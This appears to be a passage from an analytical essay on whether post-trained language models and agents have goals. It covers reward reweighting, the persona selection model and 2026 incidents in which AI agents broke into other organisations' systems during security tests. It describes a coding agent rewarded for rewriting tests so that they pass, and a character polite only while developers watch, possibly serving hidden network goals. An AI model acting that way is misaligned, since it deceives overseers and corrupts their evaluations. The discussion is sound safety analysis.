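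This has the same form as a Bayesian update, with the reward in place of the evidence. Suppose a base model flatters the user in 1% of its answers, and raters give flattering answers one extra point. With β = 1, the share of flattering answers rises to 2.7%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.6%. In the first case the new model still mostly predicts the original training text, but in the second the reward mostly determines its answers.

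The formula puts no restriction on why an answer scores well. If the score depends on what happens after the model acts, the reweighting favours actions that lead to high-scoring results. Suppose a coding agent takes 200 steps and earns a point if its program passes a set of tests at the end. Training strengthens the steps that led to success, including an edit at step 3 that became useful only at step 150. If rewriting the tests makes them pass, training strengthens that too. porby's argument about predictive training assumes fixed targets and no credit for later results, so it gives no reason to expect this agent to lack goals.

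In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of other organisations during security tests. These incidents are evidence about the kind of system developers build from base models, but they do not directly test porby's claim about base models themselves, because the agents were not pure predictors.

### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training changes a language model less than it might seem to. The model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates. In the terms used earlier, the Assistant is a simulacrum, and its preferences exist at the trajectory level.

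We can picture the selection as a Bayesian update. Suppose a model gives equal weight to two characters, one who answers a rude question politely 90% of the time and one who does so 60% of the time. After ten polite answers, the first character has about 58 times the weight of the second. This would explain why training on a few situations can change behaviour in many others, since each example is evidence about what sort of character is speaking. But a character who is polite by nature and one who is polite only while developers are watching would produce the same ten answers. Their relative weights would not change, so the choice between them would depend on what the model learned from its original training text.

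Marks and colleagues support their account with evidence from models' behaviour, how training generalises, and research on models' internal workings. Anthropic's summary of *The persona selection model* mentions that the company's assistant, Claude, once promised staff that it would bring them their snacks itself, and described the blazer and tie it would have on. This error is easier to explain if Claude was playing a character based on human office workers than if it was working out its answers from facts about itself. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding admirable examples of AI to training data. This advice fits the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which training on documents about well-behaved AI systems sharply reduced harmful choices.

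Even if the account is right, a post-trained model may fail porby's preference clause. A base model plays the Assistant only if its input calls for that character, whereas post-training makes the Assistant the default for a very wide range of inputs. If the Assistant prefers honest government and the model acts on that preference in every conversation, the model resembles porby's thermostat after someone has set it. Whether it fails the clause depends on how it continues text that has no assistant in it. For example, if it continues a corrupt minister's diary as the base model would, the preference still belongs to the character, but if it repeatedly makes the minister feel guilty for no apparent reason, the preference has spread to the model's other predictions.

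*The persona selection model* leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, including whether there is any source of agency outside it. The network may be a neutral simulator, with all the goals belonging to the Assistant. Or post-training may have given the network goals of its own, and it plays the Assistant to serve them. Ordinary conversations would look the same in both cases. Longer training on whole episodes makes the second possibility more plausible, because it rewards whatever process achieves the result, whether or not a character from the training text would have acted that way.
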